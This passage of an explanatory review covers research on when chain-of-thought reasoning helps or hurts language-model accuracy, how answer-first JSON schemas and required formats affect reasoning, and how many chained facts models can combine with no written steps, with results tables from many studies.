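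Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. The gain reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems, while scores on commonsense and reading questions barely changed. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, showed a modest gain, and up to 95% of it came from questions where an equals sign appeared in either the question or the model's response. Because the equals sign may come from the response, this split partly sorts questions by the method the model used to answer them.

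Written reasoning does not help with every question that takes several steps. It brought no overall improvement on MuSiQue, where each question needs one fact to look up the next, such as a question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". Sprague and colleagues argue that the steps help when there is a lot to calculate and keep track of. To test this, they had models first write a plan for each problem, such as a short Python program for a word problem. On many datasets, models that answered directly after writing the plan showed little of the usual gain. Most of it appeared only when the model also worked through the plan step by step. Running the program in a Python interpreter usually did better still. The small gain from a plan alone agrees with Wei's equation control, in which the model also had a plan but no room to work through it.

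Later models often reason without being asked, which makes the comparison harder to run. *Prompting Science Report 2*, a 2025 study from the Wharton School, tested eight models on 198 PhD-level science questions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning generally raised the average scores of models without built-in reasoning slightly, but it also made their answers more variable, and they sometimes missed questions they would otherwise have got right. The request made little difference for models that wrote out steps by default.

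### The 2026 test of serial depth

If written steps help because one pass through the model has too few layers for a long calculation, direct answers should get worse as the number of dependent steps grows, and reasoned answers should not. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested this on three open models from 2024. Reasoned answers could use up to 2,048 tokens, and direct answers up to 32 on most benchmarks. Kurtulush used 800 questions from each benchmark except HumanEval, which has 164 programming tasks. The table shows the percentage correct without and then with written reasoning.

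| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

The gains were 54 to 68 points on mathematics, but at most 4.6 on MMLU and ARC. Kurtulush's preregistered prediction that reasoning would lower MMLU scores was wrong. The models may have seen MMLU and ARC questions in training, so their high scores when answering directly are weak evidence that those questions need little computation.

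More informative is the breakdown of GSM8K by the number of calculations in the reference solution. Without written steps, Qwen2.5-32B solved 54.2% of the one-step problems, 53.8% of those with two or three steps, 18.0% of those with four to six and just one of the 14 longest. With written steps it stayed above 91% throughout. MATH showed the same decline, from 45.5% to 15.4%. (Kurtulush reports one for HumanEval as well, but the direct scores in that breakdown average about 16%, against 62% in the main results, so it is safer to ignore it.)

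These results are consistent with a limit on serial depth but do not establish one. Problems with more steps also tend to be longer and contain more quantities, so there is more to misread. The 32-token limit leaves room for a short equation, so some "direct" answers may have included one. The theorem that inspired the study does not settle the question either, because it guarantees failure only on prompts above a certain length, and the smallest such length for the three models is about 10 to the power 10³⁴ tokens.

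Memorised answers are a less likely explanation for the gains, which were still 60 to 65 points when Kurtulush repeated the GSM8K test with new names and numbers in the problems.

Written reasoning can change many answers without changing average accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B scored 90.5% on ARC under both prompts, but 39 questions went from wrong to right with written reasoning and another 39 went from right to wrong. So the lack of a gain does not show that the answers were already determined and the reasoning only justified them.

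### Content, computation or habit

These comparisons show that writing steps first makes a model more accurate on some tasks, but they are much weaker evidence of why. A model that writes "23 − 5 = 18" then has the number 18 in its input, but it has also run a forward pass for every token it wrote. Kurtulush acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate these two effects, so the extra computation could explain its results equally well. Sprague's group argue that, because direct answers use much less computation, a fair comparison would give them the same amount, for example by combining the answers to several prompts.

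Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, conclude that the content of the steps matters and their length does not. Wei's experiment with dots suggests the same, but a model that has never learned to use dots may be unable to benefit from them.

A third possibility is that some of the loss comes from the unfamiliar format and not from the missing steps. Developers now train most models to answer mathematics questions in steps, and a prompt that forbids this departs from that training. This objection applies less to Wei's answer-first control than to recent tests, because the models of 2022 had much less of this training and the prompt included eight examples of the format.

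### When reasoning first makes answers worse

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for tasks where reasoning first makes models less accurate, starting from tasks that people do worse when they have to put their thoughts into words. In one task, the model sees 15 strings of letters that follow hidden rules and must decide whether a new string follows them. GPT-4o got 87.5% right when it answered directly and 64.4% when it reasoned first, where guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, got 57.7% on a subset where GPT-4o's direct answers reached 94.0%, though this compares two different models. Reasoning first reduced accuracy less for most of the other models, and it didn't reduce Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at all.

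Written reasoning also made all six models tested worse at recognising a face among similar ones. In a third task, models had to learn labels that followed a simple rule with exceptions. With reasoning, they needed up to 331% more passes through the examples to learn all the labels.

Liu and colleagues suggest that language is poorly suited to these tasks because it has few words for small differences between faces and encourages broad rules that fail on exceptions. They also tested models on three tasks where thinking aloud hurts people for reasons that may not apply to models. One was choosing between options with many features, which strains human memory, but a model has the whole list in its input. Reasoning did not consistently hurt the models on these three tasks. Human performance is therefore a useful but rough guide to where reasoning might hurt a model.

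Text that a model has just written can also mislead it. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a system that chooses between statements about an image. Its developers put the answer first so that the model's own remarks about a wrong statement could not sway its choice. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this changed 39 of 500 answers, correcting 29 and making eight right ones wrong. Reasoning first can also lower accuracy because some responses end before they reach an answer. This happened in 3.2% of the reason-first responses from a related 8-billion-parameter model, although excluding them hardly changed the gap between the two orders. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) also found that answers were harder to extract when the explanation came first, and that the order mattered much more for LLaVA than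 for another image model.

Many models now have a switch for their built-in reasoning, so researchers can compare the same weights with it on and off. Results from 2026 are mixed:

- On character-level tasks such as recognising palindromes, *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that reasoning lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.6-27B and made almost no difference to Gemma 4 31B. Its explanation is that the models could already do most of these tasks, so the extra text mainly added chances to get the format wrong.
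- *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that reasoning helped with questions about what a speaker really means. It hurt on some physics and wording tricks, where the model's first answer was sometimes right and it then argued itself out of it.
- In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), models gave a source with dubious numbers about as much weight as a sound one, provided its method seemed plausible. This held for three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B, with reasoning on or off.

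*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer reasoning goes with more mistakes on questions about what other people believe. This could be because hard questions make models write more, but limiting the length of the reasoning reduced the problem, which suggests that some of the extra text did harm. The models also tended to start from the multiple-choice options and look for reasons to pick one, and they did better when they had to reason before matching their conclusion to an option. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models beat ordinary ones on four of six benchmarks but lost on LogiQA2, a logic test that the paper treats as mostly pattern recognition. The reasoning and ordinary models were trained separately, so the written reasoning was not the only difference between them.

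### Explanations before a grade

Developers often use one model to grade another's output, and must decide whether the grader should give its reasons before or after the score. In *LLM as a Scorer*, Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024) found that the order changed the scores models gave to dialogues, and that putting reasons first produced more comprehensive evaluations. A more comprehensive evaluation is not necessarily closer to human judgment.

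Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how well LLM graders agreed with human preferences. The graders either scored two responses separately from 1 to 9 or picked the better one, with or without a brief explanation first. Wang and colleagues used both the most likely score and the average of all possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each. In their illustration, two stories tie with a most likely score of 5, but the first wins on the average, 3.84 to 3.31.

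The table shows how often the graders agreed with the preferred response on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 such pairs. For these results, the researchers used these probabilities instead of the single most likely judgement.

| Grader | Scoring separately: explained first → not explained | Picking the better one: explained first → not explained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4 → 88.0 | 88.6 → 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7 → 79.3 | 74.2 → 68.6 |
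| Mistral-7B | 63.8 → 72.1 | 63.9 → 59.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.6 → 75.2 | 69.7 → 48.8 |

For separate scores, every grader did better without the explanation. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the explanation removing information about uncertainty. Before writing anything, a grader may spread its probability over several scores. Once it has written an assessment, nearly all the probability goes to the score that fits it. For GPT-4o, the spread of the scores was less than half as wide after an explanation. If the developer uses only the most likely score, the information about uncertainty is discarded with or without an explanation. In that case, GPT-4o did slightly better with the explanation, at 85.1% against 84.0%.

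Unlike in scoring, the three small models did worse at picking the better of two responses when they didn't write an explanation. Comparing two texts probably takes more work than scoring one, and there the benefit of reasoning outweighed the loss. GPT-4o could apparently make the comparison without writing out any reasoning.

Even a single rating might serve as a written reasoning step. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna rated the overall quality of explanations of why a request had failed. It gave this rating either alone or after rating whether someone who acted on the explanation would succeed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the quality rating scored 0.89 at separating good explanations from bad ones when given alone, and 0.94 when given after the other rating. The improvement could come from the rating Luna had just written or from having the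 other question in the prompt.

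## How the required form of an answer changes the reasoning

When a model reasons in the same text that it gives to the user, any rule about that text also constrains the reasoning. "Answer in one word" leaves no room for written steps, and "start with a clear yes or no" puts the answer before them. Even a request to sound confident may discourage a model from trying an approach and then dropping it. People write such instructions to suit the reader or a program that will process the reply, but the instructions also affect how many forward passes the model runs before it answers and what those passes can build on.

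### Two fields in two orders

Programs often need a model's reply in JSON, a format that labels each piece of information with a name. A schema lists the fields a reply must contain. These two schemas have the same fields:

| | Reasoning first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | `{"reasoning": text, "answer": number}` | `{"answer": number, "reasoning": text}` |
| Reply to (14 + 9 − 5) × 2 | `{"reasoning": "14 + 9 = 23. 23 − 5 = 18. 18 × 2 = 36.", "answer": 36}` | `{"answer": 36, "reasoning": "14 + 9 = 23. 23 − 5 = 18. 18 × 2 = 36."}` |
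| Steps written before the answer | 3 | 0 |

If a JSON reply puts the answer field before the reasoning field, an autoregressive model produces the answer without chain-of-thought and then adds an explanation. Most programs treat this reply as identical to one with the reasoning first, because the order of fields in JSON carries no meaning.

Dylan Castillo's *Structured outputs* (2024) compared two such schemas on reasoning puzzles, running GPT-4o three times on each. GPT-4o got 46.7% right when the schema put the reasoning first and 33.3% when it put the answer first. The sample was small and the margins of error overlapped, but the difference was still significant in a test that compared the schemas question by question.

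The order of the fields can also change without the developer noticing. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, Castillo traced a drop in Gemini's scores to software that sorted the fields alphabetically, which puts "answer" before "reasoning".

### The dispute over structured output

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that structured formats make models reason worse. Their strictest condition was JSON mode, a setting meant to guarantee valid JSON. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in plain text and in JSON mode. In the Last Letter task, the model joins the last letters of several names.

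| Model | Last Letter | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7 → 1.8 | 76.6 → 29.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.4 → 0.7 | 89.3 → 47.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.1 → 7.6 | 74.7 → 65.4 |

In JSON mode, every one of GPT-3.5's replies to the Last Letter task gave the answer before the reasoning. The model's collapse on that task is therefore weak evidence against JSON itself. On classification tasks, which need less reasoning, JSON mode often did as well as plain text or better. For example, Gemini's accuracy at choosing among 49 medical diagnoses rose from 41.6% with plain text to 84.9% with JSON mode.

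Tam's group also tried asking for JSON in the prompt. Claude 3 Haiku's score on GSM8K fell from 86.5% to 23.4%, but about 60% of its JSON replies had formatting errors, so the drop is hard to interpret. Llama 3 8B is a better example because almost all of its replies were valid, yet it still lost about 40 points on Last Letter.

Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, disputed the results on behalf of .txt, a company that works on structured generation. Kurt pointed out that the prompts for plain text and JSON differed. One JSON-mode prompt told Llama that it "must use the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. Kurt wrote a prompt with a worked JSON example that put the reasoning before the answer, and used software to enforce the format. Llama then scored slightly higher with the enforced format than without it on all three of the original paper's reasoning tasks, for example 77% against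 73% on Last Letter. The method of extracting answers also affected the scores. The same plain-text replies scored 35% with a strict search pattern, 57% with the language model that Tam's group used to read the answers, and 61% with a more flexible pattern.

Kurt's company has an interest in the outcome, but an independent replication, Castillo's *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, supports the result for Llama. It also tested GPT-4o-mini, where Kurt's rebuttal held only in part. The format made little difference on GSM8K and Last Letter. On Shuffled Objects, which requires tracking objects as they are swapped, plain text scored 95.1% and enforced JSON 89.8%. With three worked examples in the prompt, plain text scored 92.7% and enforced JSON 65.9%.

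Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o closely matched prompts for plain text, JSON, XML and YAML. Every format had a part for reasoning and a part for the answer. They report no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios, which are 24 comparisons each judged at two levels of statistical significance. At the stricter level, only two comparisons showed an effect. JSON lowered accuracy on Shuffled Objects from 99.2% to 96.5%, and YAML raised it on Last Letter from 94.0% to 97.7%. A non-significant result does not prove that a format has no effect, especially on a small dataset, but they found no large losses like those in the first study.

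### Where the loss comes from

Software can enforce a format by blocking every token that would break it, a method called grammar-constrained decoding. If p is the model's probability for the next token x, the software samples from

p′(x) ∝ p(x) if x is valid at this point, and p′(x) = 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model gives 90% of its probability to "Let", the start of a written solution, 8% to "36" and 2% to "23". If the format requires a number next, the software discards "Let" and rescales the other two to 80% and 20%. The model then has to answer at a point where it would otherwise have started reasoning.

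*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) shows theoretically that if a format allows only a fixed set of short answers, such as yes or no, the model stays within TC0, just as it does when it answers at once. Extending the format to allow enough free reasoning before the answer restores the power that a chain of thought provides, and the final answer still follows the required format.

Most of the accuracy lost when a format is required seems to come from asking for the format in the prompt rather than from enforcing it. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested six open models with up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, science and logic puzzles. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. These formats had a reasoning field before the answer, so the order of the fields does not explain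 the loss. Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost almost no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format, and sometimes improved.

When software forced GPT-5.4 nano to write XML, its accuracy on the MATH-500 problems fell by about 59 percentage points. It sometimes filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues suspect that the model's training in structured output covered mainly JSON.

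A required format can also get a model to reason before it answers. On logic puzzles, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano tended to start its plain-text replies with a table of the solution, filled in before it had worked through the clues. When required to answer in JSON, it reasoned in a separate field first, and its accuracy rose.

The amount of structure also matters. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) tested several models on 100 hard competition problems, using four JSON schemas of increasing complexity. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

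| Model | Free reasoning | Answer field only | One reasoning field added | Structured steps | Long nested schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 17.0 | 58.7 | 54.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0 | 53.7 | 58.3 | 47.1 | 36.3 |

For GPT-4o, adding one reasoning field to the answer-only schema recovered the entire drop in score. The other two models scored surprisingly well with the answer-only schema. Fan requested these formats in the prompt but didn't enforce them, so the models may have written their working outside the JSON. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to reply only with a function call, a structured request to another program, the model wrote no visible reasoning beforehand and scored 10%, compared with 60% when it could reason freely.

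Fan attributes the losses under the long schema to competition between the mathematics and keeping track of brackets, fields and quotation marks. The evidence for this differs by model. Most of Haiku's loss came from a limit of 2,048 tokens, which cut off 49% of its replies. With 8,192 tokens it scored 84.0%, close to the 88.7% it reached with free reasoning in that comparison. GPT-4o-mini never hit the limit, and more room did not help it. It scored 53.7% when Fan asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose, against 34.3% in JSON, so the detailed instructions alone do not account for its loss.

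Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first seemed unaffected by the long schema, scoring 93%, but it scored 60% and 63% in two later runs. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how the company served the model. Whatever the cause, the result is weak support for the claim that strong models are unaffected.

The required format can change a model's answer even when there is nothing to work out. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) used requests such as "Name a tree", where any tree will do. Models gave somewhat more conventional answers in a structured format than in prose, although only six of the 44 showed a clear change when examined individually. Lost computation cannot explain this difference. A request for JSON may make a model draw on different habits learned in training, which could also contribute to the losses on harder tasks.

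### How short the reasoning can be

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, 71% of the structured replies were shorter than the plain ones. Right answers turned wrong least often when the length stayed about the same, and most often when the format made a reply much shorter or much longer. Formats may therefore reduce accuracy partly by shortening replies.

Models can usually leave out a good deal. In *The Benefits of a Concise Chain of Thought*, from 2024, Renze and Guven asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to reason step by step but concisely. Their replies were about half as long, with little change in accuracy overall, but GPT-3.5 did much worse on mathematics. Xu and colleagues went further in 2025 with *Chain of Draft*, which tells the model to keep only a minimal draft of each step, five words at most. For a problem about how many lollipops Jason gave away, the draft is little more than "20 − x =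 12; x = 8". Their results on GSM8K were:

| Model | No written steps | Chain of Draft | Full chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 91.1%, 44 tokens | 95.4%, 205 tokens |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 91.4%, 40 tokens | 95.8%, 190 tokens |

With GPT-4o, short drafts used a fifth of the tokens of full written reasoning and kept about nine-tenths of its gain over direct answers. The drafts keep the intermediate results and leave out the surrounding sentences, which fits the idea that the model mainly depends on having those results in its input. But the method relied on worked examples in the prompt, and without them Claude's advantage over direct answers shrank to under four points.

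Developers can also state a limit in tokens. In *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*, Han and colleagues chose a limit for each question and cut the length of the reasoning by about two-thirds with only a small loss of accuracy. Very tight limits shortened the reasoning less than moderate ones did. In one example, a model used 258 tokens with no limit, 86 when told to use fewer than 50, and 157 when told to use fewer than 10.

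Reasoning does seem to have a minimum length. In *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), Lee, Che and Peng compared many prompts that ask for shorter reasoning, for example by limiting the number of words or leaving out punctuation. Accuracy depended mostly on the length of the resulting reasoning and much less on its style. They propose that each problem has a "token complexity" for a given model, a length below which the model tends to fail. Their prompts usually produced reasoning well above that minimum, because the models did not shorten their work enough on easy problems. The threshold depends on both the model and the problem, so it does not give the fewest steps that any model would need.

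Other evidence favours longer reasoning. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* cites a 2024 experiment in which lengthening the reasoning steps improved accuracy even though it added no new information.

A shorter chain of thought may mean that the model reached its answer earlier, or only that it stopped sooner. To distinguish these cases, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, interrupted models after a fixed number of reasoning tokens and made them choose an answer. Telling Alibaba's Qwen3-14B its token limit shortened typical reasoning by 12 to 17% but did not consistently improve accuracy at the same cut-off. The size of the stated limit also had little effect on reasoning length. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the median was about 3,740 tokens with a stated limit of 512 and 3,925 with a limit of 16,384.

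An instruction to reason concisely and prioritise an early usable answer worked better. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, it raised accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%. Part of the gain came from the model finishing sooner, but the instruction also added 2.7 points when the model was still reasoning at 512 tokens both with and without it. At 2,048 tokens, the gain was too small to be certain.

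### Defending an answer already given

A conversational reply can have the same problem as an answer-first schema. People expect the reply to a yes-or-no question to start with yes or no and then give reasons. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 whether certain numbers were prime, whether a US senator had ever represented a given state and attended a given university, and whether a traveller could get from one city to another using only the flights on a list. The models opened with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time.

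In one example, GPT-4 said that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. The number is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9,685. GPT-4 correctly said no when asked separately whether 13 divides 9,677. The researchers also asked each model, in new conversations, about the false claims it had used to justify wrong answers. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its errors and GPT-4 recognised 87%.

The models had written claims that they could often identify as false, probably because getting the first word right required more computation than one forward pass could do, and the models then wrote the rest of the reply to fit that word. Asking them to think step by step removed many of the errors. The error rates should be interpreted with some caution because every question of a given type had the same correct answer. For example, all the numbers were prime, so a model that habitually answered "no" would fail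 on all of them.

The architecture allows a model to write "No, wait, that's wrong" right after a mistake, but later studies found that models without a separate reasoning phase often did not do so. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) found that models infrequently retracted wrong answers that they could recognise as wrong when asked separately. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same errors either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. On average, 14 models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own replies that they could correct in the user's message. Adding "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap. The models were evidently able to correct themselves but seldom began to, perhaps because their training texts contain few examples of someone making a mistake and then fixing it.

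Reasoning models backtrack more often because reinforcement learning rewards a correct final answer regardless of what came before it, but they can still get stuck on a wrong answer. Carlon and colleagues took unfinished Qwen reasoning that gave a wrong answer when interrupted, and let the model continue. It recovered in 26.5 to 38.2% of cases, depending on the test, compared with 20.0 to 30.1% when it had to answer immediately. It ended on the same wrong answer in 35.8 to 55.8% of cases. The model had not always written that answer down before the interruption, so these results reflect more than a failure to retract stated answers.

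### Reasoning in a separate phase

If the trouble comes from combining the reasoning with the reply, separating them should help. The simplest way is to make two requests, one for a free answer and one to convert it into the required format. In 72 comparisons with a single structured reply, Lee and colleagues found that using two requests significantly improved accuracy in 42 and reduced it in two. The two steps can also be separated within one reply. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) let a model write freely until it produces a trigger token, after which software enforces the format. Banerjee and colleagues' system similarly switches between free and constrained writing, and scored up to 10 points higher than other methods on symbolic reasoning problems.

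Reasoning models separate their reasoning from the reply by design, so a one-word answer can follow thousands of tokens of reasoning. The order of the fields in the reply should also matter much less, because the model can copy an answer it has already worked out.

Lee and colleagues tested this by switching on the reasoning phase in their six open models. On mathematics, the average loss from a required format fell from between 5 and 10 points, depending on the model, to at most 3. The request for a format hardly affected the reasoning itself. Questions that led to long reasoning when the reply was plain text also did so when it had to be structured, and fewer than 3% of the sentences in the reasoning mentioned the format. Quality still fell for essays and other writing in LaTeX, a typesetting format, because the model has to compose the text in the visible reply and cannot finish it beforehand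 and copy it out. Using two requests instead of one recovered part of that loss.

The evidence on stronger models is more limited. Yuan and colleagues found OpenAI's reasoning model o3 less sensitive to format than GPT-4o. In Fan's test of Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 competition problems, turning on extended thinking raised accuracy in JSON from 91.0% to 94.7% and narrowed the gap between JSON and free reasoning from 5.3 points to 2.3. Both gaps could be due to chance.

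With the reasoning phase switched off, the model can reason only in its reply. When Carlon and colleagues prevented Qwen3-14B from reasoning in either place, it answered 50.4% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly. Its accuracy rose to 60.0% with up to 512 tokens of reasoning, 70.8% with up to 2,048 and 76.6% with up to 8,192, almost the same as with no limit. Replacing the unfinished reasoning with reasoning of the same length from another question lowered accuracy by 17.8 points, which shows that its content mattered.

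A lower effort setting can be more accurate when the length of the reasoning is limited. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models have low, medium and high settings. Carlon and colleagues let the models finish at low or medium effort, then compared those answers with answers from high-effort reasoning stopped at the same length. The lower settings were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate. At a fixed limit of 512 tokens, most of their advantage came from finishing within the limit when the high-effort run did not. High effort could be more accurate if allowed to finish.

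Models that had finished at lower effort were also more certain when they were wrong. They gave the correct option a probability below one in 10,000 in 20.9 to 36.0% of cases, depending on the model and test, compared with 0.2 to 11.7% for the interrupted high-effort runs.

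## How much models can solve with no written steps

Researchers test how much a model can compute before it writes by giving it questions and accepting only the answer. This was easy with older models, which usually answered at once if the prompt told them to. With reasoning models, researchers have to suppress the reasoning and check that it was absent. They also have to rule out ways the model could get the answer right without working it out.

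### Instructions, checks and guards

For a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Subramani tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with instructions not to reason or work anything out, and to "Emit the final answer on your very first token." Most questions ended with a request for exactly one word. Subramani confirmed from OpenAI's token counts that every reply used zero reasoning tokens.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) worked around this by writing the start of the model's reply for it and putting 20 solved examples in the prompt. Greenblatt also limited replies to 20 tokens and marked any reply that came back with reasoning as wrong. The service might still have hidden some reasoning, but Greenblatt put the chance that this seriously inflated Gemini's scores at a bit under 10%.

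Even an immediate answer can be right for the wrong reasons. Greenblatt wrote questions that chain several facts together, and designed them to guard against three problems:

- **Guessing.** Each type of question has many possible answers, so a model that always gives the most common one scores below 5%.
- **Memorised answers.** The questions combine unrelated facts. One asks who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium, and few web pages are likely to contain that combination.
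- **Shortcuts.** The phrase "17th US president" appears so often beside the name Andrew Johnson that a model may treat it as another name for him. A question about the 17th president's birthday then takes one lookup instead of two, so Greenblatt avoided such phrases.

*Opening the Black Box*, a survey from January 2026, describes other shortcuts models take, such as linking the first item in a chain directly to the last, or doing arithmetic as if the order of the operations did not matter.

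The tester also needs to check that the model knows the facts. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 99.7% of Greenblatt's single-step questions, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason first. So when it fails without reasoning, it nearly always knows the facts but fails to combine them.

### Two facts in a row

Greenblatt's simplest questions have two hops, meaning two lookups where the second depends on the first. One example is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon.

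Press and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "compositionality gap" for how often a model gets a two-hop question wrong although it can answer both of the single questions. They found a considerable gap in several models, including ones with 175 billion parameters. Correct answers to two-hop questions were hard to interpret. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) describes work by Yang and colleagues (2024) as inconclusive, because models did much better in some subject areas than in others. Memorization could also explain many of the correct answers. A model trained on thousands of pages that mention both "Imagine" and Yoko Ono may connect the two without first identifying John Lennon.

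Balesni and colleagues removed this doubt by teaching models invented facts. For example, in one document Russ is married to Hay, and in another Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is where Russ's spouse was born. The researchers trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 such pairs of facts. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, to show the models how to combine facts. The researchers tested the models on the other 243 pairs.

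The models recalled the individual facts perfectly and could combine them when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer at once, their accuracy was no better than chance. There was also no sign of partial progress, since the two models where the researchers could measure it assigned the right answer about as low a probability as an answer taken from another question.

The order in which the model stores facts doesn't seem to fully explain the failure. The model can't use the second fact if it is stored in a lower layer than the first, but facts stored at random would be in a workable order about half the time, so accuracy should have been near 50%. To check, the researchers trained Llama's lower layers on the first facts and higher layers on the second, and accuracy didn't improve. Rewarding the model during training for representing the intermediate name, Hay, in its activations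 didn't help either.

Putting the two facts in the same training document, or in the prompt, did help. The models also had some success when only one of the facts was invented. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, and then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model knew more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered roughly 20% of the combined questions correctly. If it had always combined the facts it knew, it would have answered about 65% correctly, so it achieved nearly a third of the possible score. It cannot have memorised these answers, because the people in the questions do not exist. A fairly small model from 2024 could therefore combine two facts in its activations, though not reliably.

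### Longer chains in later models

Greenblatt's questions use only real facts, which models seem to combine more easily than invented ones. The scores below for Claude and Gemini are for the question alone. GPT-4's scores are its best from several versions of the prompt.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |

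Greenblatt's headline figures for Gemini are higher, at 60% and 34%, because they come from prompts with filler tokens after the question. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. Progress between releases was uneven, with Opus 4 doing better than the newer Opus 4.5.

Two further tests show which part of the task is hard. In the first, Greenblatt put a table of all the possible facts for each hop into the prompt, so Opus 4.5 only had to match entries, without recalling any facts. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. So it could follow a chain of four steps, but not when it had to recall the fact for each step from its weights. In the second test, models had to recall several unrelated facts and add them up, such as the number of symphonies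 Bruckner composed and the age at which Byron died. Models did better on these sums, where no lookup depends on another, than on chains with the same number of facts, but the difference was smaller than Greenblatt had expected.

The experiments also tested a prediction by the AI researcher Leo Gao, who suggested in January 2023 that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without a chain of thought. He proposed two questions as tests. The easier one asks for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered it correctly in all 128 attempts. The harder one asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Both Claude models failed it every time, while Gemini 3 Pro got it right in 20% of attempts, or 80% with filler tokens.

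### GPT-6 Astra and the airport question

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Subramani wrote 24 prompts and tested them on Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model was given two of the prompts 50 times and the others 20 times, for a total of 540 samples per model. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

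The most informative prompts are four versions of one question. The longest asks for a chemical element, and the model has to get there as follows:

1. Find the city where Albert Einstein was born.
2. Find the longest river that flows through it.
3. Find the national capital farthest downstream on that river.
4. Find the inventor whose name that capital's international airport carries.
5. Count the letters in the inventor's surname.
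6. Find the element with that atomic number.

Subramani made the shorter versions by supplying the results of the first steps, which are Ulm, the Danube and Belgrade. (The post leaves out the final answers so that future models do not learn them in training.)

| The question starts from | Steps left | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |
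| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Einstein's birth city | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |

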